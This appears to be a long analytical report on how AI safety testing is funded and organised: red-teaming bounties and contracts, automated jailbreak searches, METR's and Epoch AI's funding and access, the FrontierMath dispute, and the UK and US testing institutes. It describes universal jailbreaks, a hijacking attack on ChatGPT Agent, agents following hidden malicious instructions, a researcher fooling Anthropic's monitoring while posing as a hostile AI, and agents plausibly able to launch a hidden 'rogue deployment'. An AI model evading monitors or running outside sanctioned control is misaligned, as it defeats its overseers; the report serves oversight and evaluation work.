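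A developer that pays only for the first report of a fault avoids paying for it twice, but testers risk earning nothing if they find no faults or if someone else reports theirs first. In a two-month Anthropic programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours testing a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VentureBeat reports that the reward was $15,000 and that nobody met the conditions for a universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, wages for the same work would have come to more than $150,000.

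Anthropic did pay after a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats in eight days, and that four teams shared $55,000. That is about 18 cents per chat, twice the figure for Gray Swan's competition. The average per winning team was $13,750, compared with Gray Swan's $2.77, mostly because Anthropic's participants had to pass eight levels, while Gray Swan's could earn money from a single failure.

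A tester who cares only about money will take part in a bounty if

**p × R > w × h**

where p is the chance of winning, R is the reward, h is the number of hours needed and w is what the tester could earn per hour elsewhere. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 229 hours, the average in an OpenAI campaign described below, and the tester could earn $100 an hour. A $25,000 reward is then worth pursuing only if the chance of winning is above 92%. Doubling the reward lowers the threshold to 46%. For an expert who needs just 10 hours, a 4% chance is enough even at the lower reward. Bounties therefore attract hobbyists and the very best professionals, and have less to offer a competent tester in between.

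In 2026 Anthropic ran a private bounty on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and a public one on a similar system. The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, two of which succeeded, each on only a single task. The private one drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic continued the private programme but paid participants by the hour, partly because the work was difficult and partly to keep them engaged.

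### Contracts pay for coverage

A client that hires testers by the hour pays whether or not they find anything, so it can direct them to dull or difficult areas. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI published the hours spent on two campaigns against a monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity content, which totaled 3,526. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks in one campaign and, in the other, for individual cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. OpenAI did not publish the testers' pay.

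The table sets those campaigns beside other work for which the hours are known.

| Testing | Hours | Findings | Hours per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, universal jailbreaks | 1,375 | 6 complete | 229 |
| OpenAI, missed cases | 2,151 | 132 confirmed | 16 |
| AISI on the same OpenAI model | about 10 | 1 universal | 10 |
| Anthropic's 2026 public bounty | about 1,000 | 2, one task each | 500 |

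Assuming testers cost $100 an hour, OpenAI spent about $23,000 for each complete universal jailbreak, close to its biology bounty at the time, and about $1,600 for each case the monitor missed. The 132 missed cases are useful together for testing the next version of the monitor, though none would be worth a large bounty alone. Judging the 279 reports added to the cost, because two expert labellers had to agree before OpenAI accepted each one.

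The average cost per finding doesn't reliably predict the cost of the next one, because so much depends on the testers' skill. OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. AISI's team needed only about 10 hours, though it was working to a somewhat different standard of success. Testing time also depends on the testers' access and tasks. AISI warned that the number of days it spent on Claude Fable 5 did not measure how robust that model's safeguards were compared with those of other models.

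Failed searches are also easier to interpret when the testers are under contract. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tasks without success, and Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days searching for universal jailbreaks and found none. In both cases Anthropic knows who tried and for how long. In an open bounty it has to guess the hours from the number of attempts, many of which may come from beginners.

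Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its release in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose firms it had worked with on earlier launches so that they could build on what they already knew. But like the auditors discussed earlier, a firm that depends on repeat business has a reason to keep its client happy.

The need for specialist knowledge is another reason to use a contract. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers automated tests, some with PhD-level experts' scores for comparison, and a manual assessment in which the organisation's own scientists examined how the model responded to biology questions whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons. A prize competition might attract thousands of people, but few of them could tell whether an answer about laboratory work was correct, let alone dangerous.

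### How far automated red teams replace people

AI models now do much of the repetitive work in red-teaming. Anthropic built a red-teaming agent from Claude Opus 4.7 and used it to attack several models on the same short cybersecurity tasks. The agent got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Human testers could not easily make this comparison, because they get tired and learn from one model to the next. Developers can also rerun automated attacks after every change to a safeguard. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI rechecked jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks, alongside further internal and external testing.

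Automated attempts are cheap individually, but a thorough search can cost more than human testers. OpenAI used computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is just over $1 million, about six times the prize pool of the 2025 competition and three times what the 3,526 human hours would have cost at $100 an hour. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

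AISI's experts nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. This is the best available evidence that skilled people are still needed even after a large automated search. It is an imperfect comparison of people and machines, because OpenAI gave AISI information about the safeguards that a real attacker would lack, and professional red teams now use automated tools themselves.

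People are also still needed to define what counts as a failure. An automated attacker can optimise against a definition of dangerous content, but if the definition is bad, the computing is wasted. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguard, which had been blocking harmless work, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.

Automation causes a different problem for competitions meant to pay for human effort. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required participants to write every submission by hand. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a study of hacking contests, argues that bans on AI help are close to unenforceable online, because organisers rarely catch anyone and large prizes increase the temptation to cheat. The organisers of one event banned around a hundred teams after it had finished. Undisclosed AI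 help may not matter to a sponsor that only wants a list of faults, but it misleads a sponsor that wants to know how long its safeguards would hold up against people.

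## METR and Epoch AI, two non-profit evaluators and their funders

METR and Epoch AI are non-profits that get most of their money from donors, whereas firms that red-team a model under contract depend on its developer for their next job. METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. METR refuses money from AI companies but needs their permission to examine unreleased models. Epoch AI accepts paid work from them, and it built its best-known benchmark for OpenAI, which owns the benchmark's problems.

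### METR's income and its rules

METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, a research group, at the end of 2023. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for joint work with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

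ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filing for 2024, shows that METR took in $13.6 million, nearly all of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million. About half the spending went on pay, and the best-paid employee received about $244,000. METR competes for researchers with AI companies whose salaries have risen steeply, and in 2025 it said hiring was the main limit on its work.

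METR's budget has since grown, but its staff is still small. Its *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than eight times what it spent in 2024, though donors may pay these over several years. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites a staff of about 35 and argues that so few people cannot oversee a company with thousands of employees.

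METR names Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AISI among its donors, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from an AI company. According to its *Why donate?* page, it also cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In 2025 METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was still open to such gifts, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. In a year like 2024, that limit would have allowed more than $6 million from people whose employers METR was testing. METR had closed this exception by late 2026.

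METR does accept model credits, and says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that accepting tokens is close to accepting cash, since they are the main product these companies sell, and thinks METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars.

The strength of the objection depends on how METR uses the tokens. When it uses a company's tokens to test that company's model, the company is supplying the thing under test, as a car maker might supply a car for a crash test. Tokens for everyday engineering are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. If 25 researchers each used $100 worth every working day, the total over 250 days would be $625,000, which METR could now afford to pay itself. Doing so and publishing the amount would answer this part of the criticism at a modest cost.

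### The price of tasks that take people days

METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. By METR's estimate, this length doubled about every seven months over six years. To put a task on the scale, METR needs people to do it, and the cost of such a human baseline follows from simple arithmetic:

**baseline cost = tasks × successful attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly pay ÷ share of attempts that succeed**

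The table assumes that a tester wants three successful attempts at each task, that 60% of attempts succeed, that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that experts cost $100 an hour.

| Length of the task | Baseline for one task | Baseline for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $500 | $10,000 |
| 8 hours | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| 40 hours | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| 200 hours | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

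The last figure is about a quarter of everything METR spent in 2024. At the same hourly rate, the 71 expert attempts behind METR's RE-Bench, which lasted up to eight hours each, would have cost about $57,000. If the length of tasks that agents can do keeps doubling every seven months, a baseline that keeps up, with the same number of tasks, will cost about 3.3 times as much each year (2^(12/7)). Cheaper tokens don't reduce this cost, and it is also hard to find people who can spare five weeks for a test.

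Somebody also has to write the tasks, and in December 2023 METR offered outsiders bounties for ideas, detailed specifications and working, tested tasks. A newer benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch, uses existing software. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and testers compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that current agents have completed MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Testers can save the cost of a baseline here by estimating the human time instead of measuring it, but the task's stated length then depends on their judgement.

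### What companies let METR see, and what they let it publish

Whatever its budget, an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR tested their most capable internal models and could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied information about how they used agents internally, how they monitored them, and incidents in which agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

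METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The second conclusion depended partly on inside information. METR expected chain-of-thought monitoring to work partly because the companies had told it enough about the models' design to establish that the models could not reason at length without writing it down. An outsider testing only public models would have had to guess whether that was true.

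Under the terms, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, as METR explained in posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies had no editorial control over the report, so they could withhold non-public evidence for a conclusion but could not change the conclusion.

These terms are much better than METR's early ones. In 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to publish its findings, and later asked people not to call those pilots audits. But the terms still vary between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept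 its conclusions and made only minor changes. The review was light and based solely on Anthropic's internal report.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published that October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. It also said that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions as far as cash is concerned, but its operational independence is less clear as long as its own engineers work with free tokens from the companies it assesses.

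METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but the redactions were also heavier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

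Critics doubt that METR has earned this trust, and much of their case concerns personal ties more than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its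 models.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes METR by applying its own conflict-of-interest policy. The policy asks staff to list every possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same jobs, gifts and friendships around an oil or tobacco company. The comparison is a fair test of public confidence, which is the policy's concern, but it is weaker as evidence of bias because it does not identify an assessment that METR got wrong.

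### FrontierMath, the benchmark that OpenAI owned

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, which were new and unpublished to reduce the chance that models had already trained on them. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%.

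On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the connection. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and been told not to discuss them by email or write them up in online editors. Many had assumed that only Epoch would ever have the answers.

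Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing, and it would receive only the problems for that set. Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying, and it got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

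The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to be open. But Epoch AI had told only some contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, though it acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling all of them, as long as it did not name the company.

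Neither OpenAI nor Epoch published the price. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems and the $300 to $1,000 per problem offered in Epoch's job advertisements. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. At the advertised rates, the problems alone would have cost $90,000 to $300,000, and the commenter's low estimate for the whole benchmark would fall to around $190,000.

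The worry was that OpenAI could train its models on the answers. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Several readers wanted a written agreement, which would at least have exposed OpenAI to legal risk if it broke it. Even a written agreement would not have reassured one of the contributing mathematicians, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was being followed, and developers sometimes train on test questions without noticing.

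Other critics pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. A developer that holds a hard benchmark can test dozens of small experimental models on it and keep the design changes that raise the score. This is far more useful than getting one score for each finished model, and OpenAI's competitors could not do it. Some contributors may have believed they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities, and would have refused to help a developer improve its models. However, one commenter doubted that 300 problems would make much difference to a company with plenty of other hard problems to train on, and another judged that the value of an informative public benchmark outweighed any help it gave OpenAI.

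The 50 held-out problems were Epoch's main safeguard. If a model scored well on the other 250 and badly on these, that would suggest it had learned the answers. But in January 2025 Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing the held-out set and had not yet verified OpenAI's 25%, although he personally believed the score was genuine. A score of 25% on only 50 problems also has a standard error of about six points, so the test would expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions but could easily miss an unfair gain of a few points.

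Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information for every sponsored benchmark. It didn't promise to withhold its tests from developers. When asked about a planned benchmark on computer use, an Epoch employee said their "best guess" was that it would stay private, but that this was not a commitment.

Epoch also continued to work for OpenAI. Its *Funders* page lists two OpenAI projects in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer collection of problems that mathematicians have not solved. A verifier is a program that checks a proposed solution, which an unsolved problem needs because there is no known answer to compare with. Both projects are useful maintenance that benchmarks often lack, but they also mean that OpenAI was a client of the group that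 compares OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Epoch discloses its corporate clients, which also include Google DeepMind and xAI, but not the fees.

### Epoch's largest donor

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations, with corporate work as a side business. Its largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The table adds up the donations of $70,000 or more that Epoch lists. It leaves out contract income and one Schmidt Sciences grant for which Epoch gives no amount.

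| Year | Coefficient Giving | All other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | none | 100% |
| 2023 | $7.11 million | $0.10 million | 99% |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | $0.08 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million | 86% |
| 2026 | $26.07 million | $0.65 million | 98% |

Over the five years, Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the listed funding. Nearly half of its total was a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. If it had withdrawn that year, the other listed donors' gifts would have replaced about a fortieth of its funding.

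In July 2026 Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch $600,000 for computing. That is 15 times what HAL's whole series of tests cost, but it would pay for only 74 tests of the newest models at $8,100 each, which is what five passes of AA-Briefcase would have cost with Claude Opus 5 that month. METR gets much of its computing free from AI companies. A donor can replace those model credits with a grant like Epoch's, but an evaluator would still need permission to test a model before release.

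Coefficient Giving has ties to the AI industry. Gyges notes that its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected METR to receive the money, but admits to having no proof. If METR's $71 million includes that sum, it is about a seventh of the total, and METR depends far less on Coefficient Giving than Epoch does. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some of the investors may have moved their Anthropic stakes into charitable vehicles, but argues that the overall structure still matters for public trust.

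AI wealth may soon supply even more of this money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that it will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. If so, a fall in AI shares would shrink the evaluators' budgets as well as the developers'.

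Epoch adds to this exposure by choosing to keep part of its diversified portfolio in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it will have more to spend if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more important. This hedge is sensible for a research group but awkward for an evaluator, because Epoch gains when investors are optimistic about the industry whose products it tests. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator that held shares in Anthropic would not be independent.

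### Looking for a changed result

FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, is the clearest case of Epoch depending on a company's money, but OpenAI measured the disputed score itself. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing or a better scaffold. The two tests also covered different selections of problems, and the model OpenAI released differed from the one it had announced in December. Epoch was still able to publish a figure that was unwelcome to its sponsor.

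OpenAI's money more clearly affected what the public knew. In December 2024, most readers thought the 25.2% score was on problems no developer had seen. Full disclosure would not have changed the score, but it would have given readers good reason to treat it more cautiously until Epoch ran its own test.

There is more direct evidence of the effects of dependence on access. METR has documented that Anthropic's redactions changed the text of METR's November 2026 assessment, though they did not keep METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

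This counts against the claim that METR simply approves what it sees, although a single disagreement cannot show how often it holds back. A veto can mislead the public even when every published review is honest. If an evaluator wrote ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and companies blocked two of those four, readers would see 25% unfavourable reviews instead of 40%. There is no evidence that a company has blocked a METR review, but if the terms also prevented METR from mentioning a veto, the public would not find out. The right to disclose redactions, which METR had in November, therefore matters more than a company's record of not using its powers.

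There is no known case of dependence on a single donor changing a result. Donors do visibly influence which subjects are studied. Coefficient Giving earmarked $2.74 million for Epoch's public tracker of data centres and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, while work on other questions had to compete for Epoch's general funds. It is also hard to predict which way a donor's influence would push a result. A donor that gives because it fears AI may prefer alarming findings, while one whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares may prefer reassuring findings about Anthropic. A company that controls access to its models has a clearer interest in reassuring findings.

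Access is also the hardest of the three to replace. An evaluator that loses a corporate client can look for another, and one that loses its main donor can cut staff and raise money elsewhere, as Epoch would have to. But only Anthropic can give METR access to Anthropic's internal models, and Gyges is right that METR's access lasts only as long as the company wishes, unless a law or binding contract requires it to continue.

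Nobody has randomly assigned AI evaluators to different payers, as economists have done with pollution auditors, so the evidence is a few cases that became public. It would help if other groups could repeat the evaluations, but secrecy limits this. They need the developer's consent to repeat METR's work on internal models, and OpenAI's agreement to share its FrontierMath problems before they can rerun those tests.

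## The British and American government testing institutes

A government can pay for AI testing out of taxes, so the tester does not need donors or fees from the companies it examines. Britain and the United States both announced AI testing institutes in November 2023. The British one is AISI, the main sponsor of the 2025 red-teaming competition. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

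### What AISI gets for its money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its funding on its website as £66 million per financial year, which matches its 2025–26 budget. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), planned £60 million for each of the following four years "to maintain current operations", a cut of 9% before inflation. Maintaining current operations is also a modest goal when the AI systems that AISI tests keep changing. By the previous section's estimate, the cost of measuring human performance on the longest tasks the best agents can do would more than triple every year.

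In October 2026, after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Four days later the Chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget. He also announced a separate £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

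The Treasury did not specify in its announcement how many years the £120 million covers. If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, when the existing plan ends, it would raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If it is spent in two years, the annual budget would double to £120 million and then fall back to £60 million, which would be awkward for an organisation that depends on keeping scarce experts.

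AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Paying 100 people the top salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, contractors, computing, prizes, and grants to outside researchers, for which AISI has more than £15 million.

AISI also has priority access to national supercomputing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It lists this access separately from its £66 million budget, so that figure probably understates what its work costs the taxpayer. The supercomputers are useful for experiments on models with downloadable weights. They help much less with Claude or GPT-6, which run on equipment their developers control, so AISI still needs the developers' cooperation.

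Developers often give AISI their models before public release. The *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) cites AISI's test of Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The minister also said that only a government can contribute classified intelligence. A private red team can establish that a model can carry out an attack, but it knows much less about whether a hostile state is preparing to use a similar model.

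AISI publishes technical papers, results for individual models and a research agenda. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. In one comparison, experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. Comparisons like this require steady funding, because the same team has to test successive generations of models with similar methods.

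### CAISSI's $10 million and the bill to raise it

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. That ratio holds for a British budget of £60 million. If AISI's budget rises to £100 million, it will be more than 13 times CAISSI's. METR spent nearly $10 million in 2024, and Epoch AI's largest grant was more than twice CAISSI's yearly budget.

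At the prices assumed in the section on red-teaming, OpenAI's human testing of GPT-5.3-Codex and its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would together cost about $1.4 million. CAISI's whole $10 million allocation would cover roughly that much work on seven models. A government tester can save money by checking a developer's results instead of repeating the entire search. But CAISI also has to pay its permanent staff, and cybersecurity is only one of the dangers it studies.

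The United States Congress controls this money through two kinds of law. An authorisation establishes an agency or programme, defines its duties and usually sets a maximum budget, but provides no money. An appropriation gives the agency legal power to spend, normally for one year. Congress often appropriates much less than it authorised. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

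Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the three figures in the debate over CAISSI:

| Measure | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | Allows spending up to this limit |
| House bill for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Would authorise later appropriations |
| Amendment to the House bill | $100 million a year | None, because its sponsor withdrew it |

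The appropriation says "up to", so the centre may not receive the full sum. The bill would also give the centre its first permanent basis in law. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered the amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it after conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The chairman of the House science committee supported a higher figure but did not want an argument over the amount to endanger the bill.

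The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. After committee approval, a bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. If this one does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses. Even if it becomes law, CAISSI will get no more money until Congress appropriates it. In November, a month into the first fiscal year that the bill covers, the Associated Press was still reporting CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year.

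OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company benefits from free expert testing and from being able to say that the government has examined its products. It may also have a political motive. Obernolte is working on a wider proposal that would combine a permanent centre with limits on many state AI laws, and a developer facing state audit requirements might well prefer a federal tester that relies on voluntary cooperation. The request is still a sign that CAISI is short of money, since OpenAI would have little reason to want the centre to grow if it expected only trouble from it.

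### What CAISSI has produced with less

CAISI has nonetheless found serious faults. In late 2024 it and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. In 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff found two security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A small team can do valuable work of this kind because it depends more on skill than on the number of tests.

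Comparing many models takes more people and computing than testing one. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. The center did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models.

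The centre has stretched its budget by working with Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers and governments. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, experts compiled the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale then tested about 30 models. They answered about half the questions accurately, and the best model answered roughly 67% accurately. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

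At the rates Epoch AI once advertised for mathematics problems, 600 questions would have cost $180,000 to $600,000, or about 2% to 6% of CAISI's yearly allocation. Scale's type of agreement with the government lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities to joint research but not pay its partner, so Scale had to find the money itself.

Scale had commercial reasons to do so. It told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any area the government cared about, so DualChem also serves as a demonstration for a potential customer. Meta, which develops models that a government might want to test, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. These interests don't make the questions bad, but the questions are secret, so CAISI has to know enough chemistry to judge for itself whether the test is fair.

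NIST is also developing its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service launched in July that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

### Lost leaders, halted reports and the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left in April after less than a week. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), the Washington Post's sources said that officials had pushed him out because of his past job, at a time when the Trump administration was in conflict with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The agency gave no reason for his departure (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s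 head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has since also been acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began to ask why. That autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press.

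Supporters of this arrangement say it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the government has been making important decisions about AI without giving the centre a leading role. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, then lifted the order within weeks, after the Commerce Secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. In July the White House set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, and did not name the centre among the participating agencies. Testing can inform such decisions only if the people making them see the results, and direct contact with the White House might help with that.

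Critics fear that political staff could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. The White House's role is informal, so a request to change a report may leave no record. If the law defined that role, Congress could ask who had requested the change and why. Outsiders also cannot look for signs of interference in evaluations that the centre does not publish.

CAISI's reports had stopped by August, and in November the Associated Press described its new arrangement of reporting to the White House as recent. This timing does not support the simplest criticism, that the arrangement caused the halt in publication. Loss of staff, the lack of a permanent director or a move towards classified testing could each explain the halt. No published evidence shows that the White House has altered a finding. For now, the harm is that the public benefits less from CAISI at the same cost.

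### Inspect, a free harness for everyone

AISI's best-known tool for other testers is Inspect, a testing harness it released in May 2024. Anyone may use, copy and change it for free.

A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver", which is the procedure or scaffold the model uses to attempt them, and a "scorer", which grades the result. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on another company's model by changing one setting, or keep the model and try a different scaffold. Inspect can run an agent's commands inside an isolated container, and it saves a readable record of each attempt, which can be opened in a viewer. A companion collection contains more than a hundred ready-made tests, many written by outside contributors. METR, which had built its own harness, has moved to Inspect.

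An invented example shows why this can be worth a government's money. Suppose that Inspect, like HAL's harness, spares testers much of the work of setting up benchmarks, and saves 200 groups ten weeks each. Those 2,000 weeks are about 40 years of work, worth $6 million at $150,000 a year. Employing eight engineers on Inspect for a year at the same rate would cost AISI $1.2 million. Testers as a whole would save five dollars for each dollar AISI spent, although AISI itself might save only a small part of that amount.

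A private firm would have trouble profiting from those savings. If it charged for the harness, many academic groups would go without or write their own, and the duplication would return. So Esposito and Zhang's argument about benchmarks also applies to harnesses, and in one respect more strongly, because a harness can run next year's tasks as easily as this year's.

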